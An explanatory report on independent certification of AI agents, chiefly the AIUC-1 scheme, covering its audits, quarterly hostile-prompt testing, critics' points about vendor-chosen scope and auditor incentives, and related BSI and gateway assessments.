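A company that buys an agent can also look for an independent certificate. The best-known one for agents is AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs AIUC-1 audits, explains that an auditor examines the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorized as an auditor.

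The scheme is spreading to the kinds of work in which reporting and customer agents are used. Sensiba carried out its first audit at Cresta, an AI platform for customer service. In November 2026, BlackLine announced that it was the first platform using agents for financial operations to earn the certificate (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). A month earlier, the AICPA, the main US accountants' association, had partnered with AIUC on certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

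Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes the scheme's weaknesses in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and which losses it covers.

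The number of tests an agent has gone through is a poor guide to its error rate. KPMG (2026) reports that its certified agent, which interviews the firm's own staff, went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented information and prompt injection. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigour but doesn't eliminate risks. A buyer of an agent that contacts customers would also need to know how many wrong replies the safeguards let through and how many good ones they stopped.

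In October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched a test of finished applications that covers a company's own data, prompts and safeguards. The test can measure whether answers are correct and factually consistent, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, so it is more relevant to content errors than a security audit is.

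The security company FIOR has a gateway that checks AI agents' permissions before they act. FIOR says the testing firm NCC Group assessed 72 security claims about the gateway and found none unmet, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. Such a gateway would still let content errors through.

Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If the vendor tested the agent without access to refunds and the buyer connects it to a payment system, the buyer has to test refunds itself.
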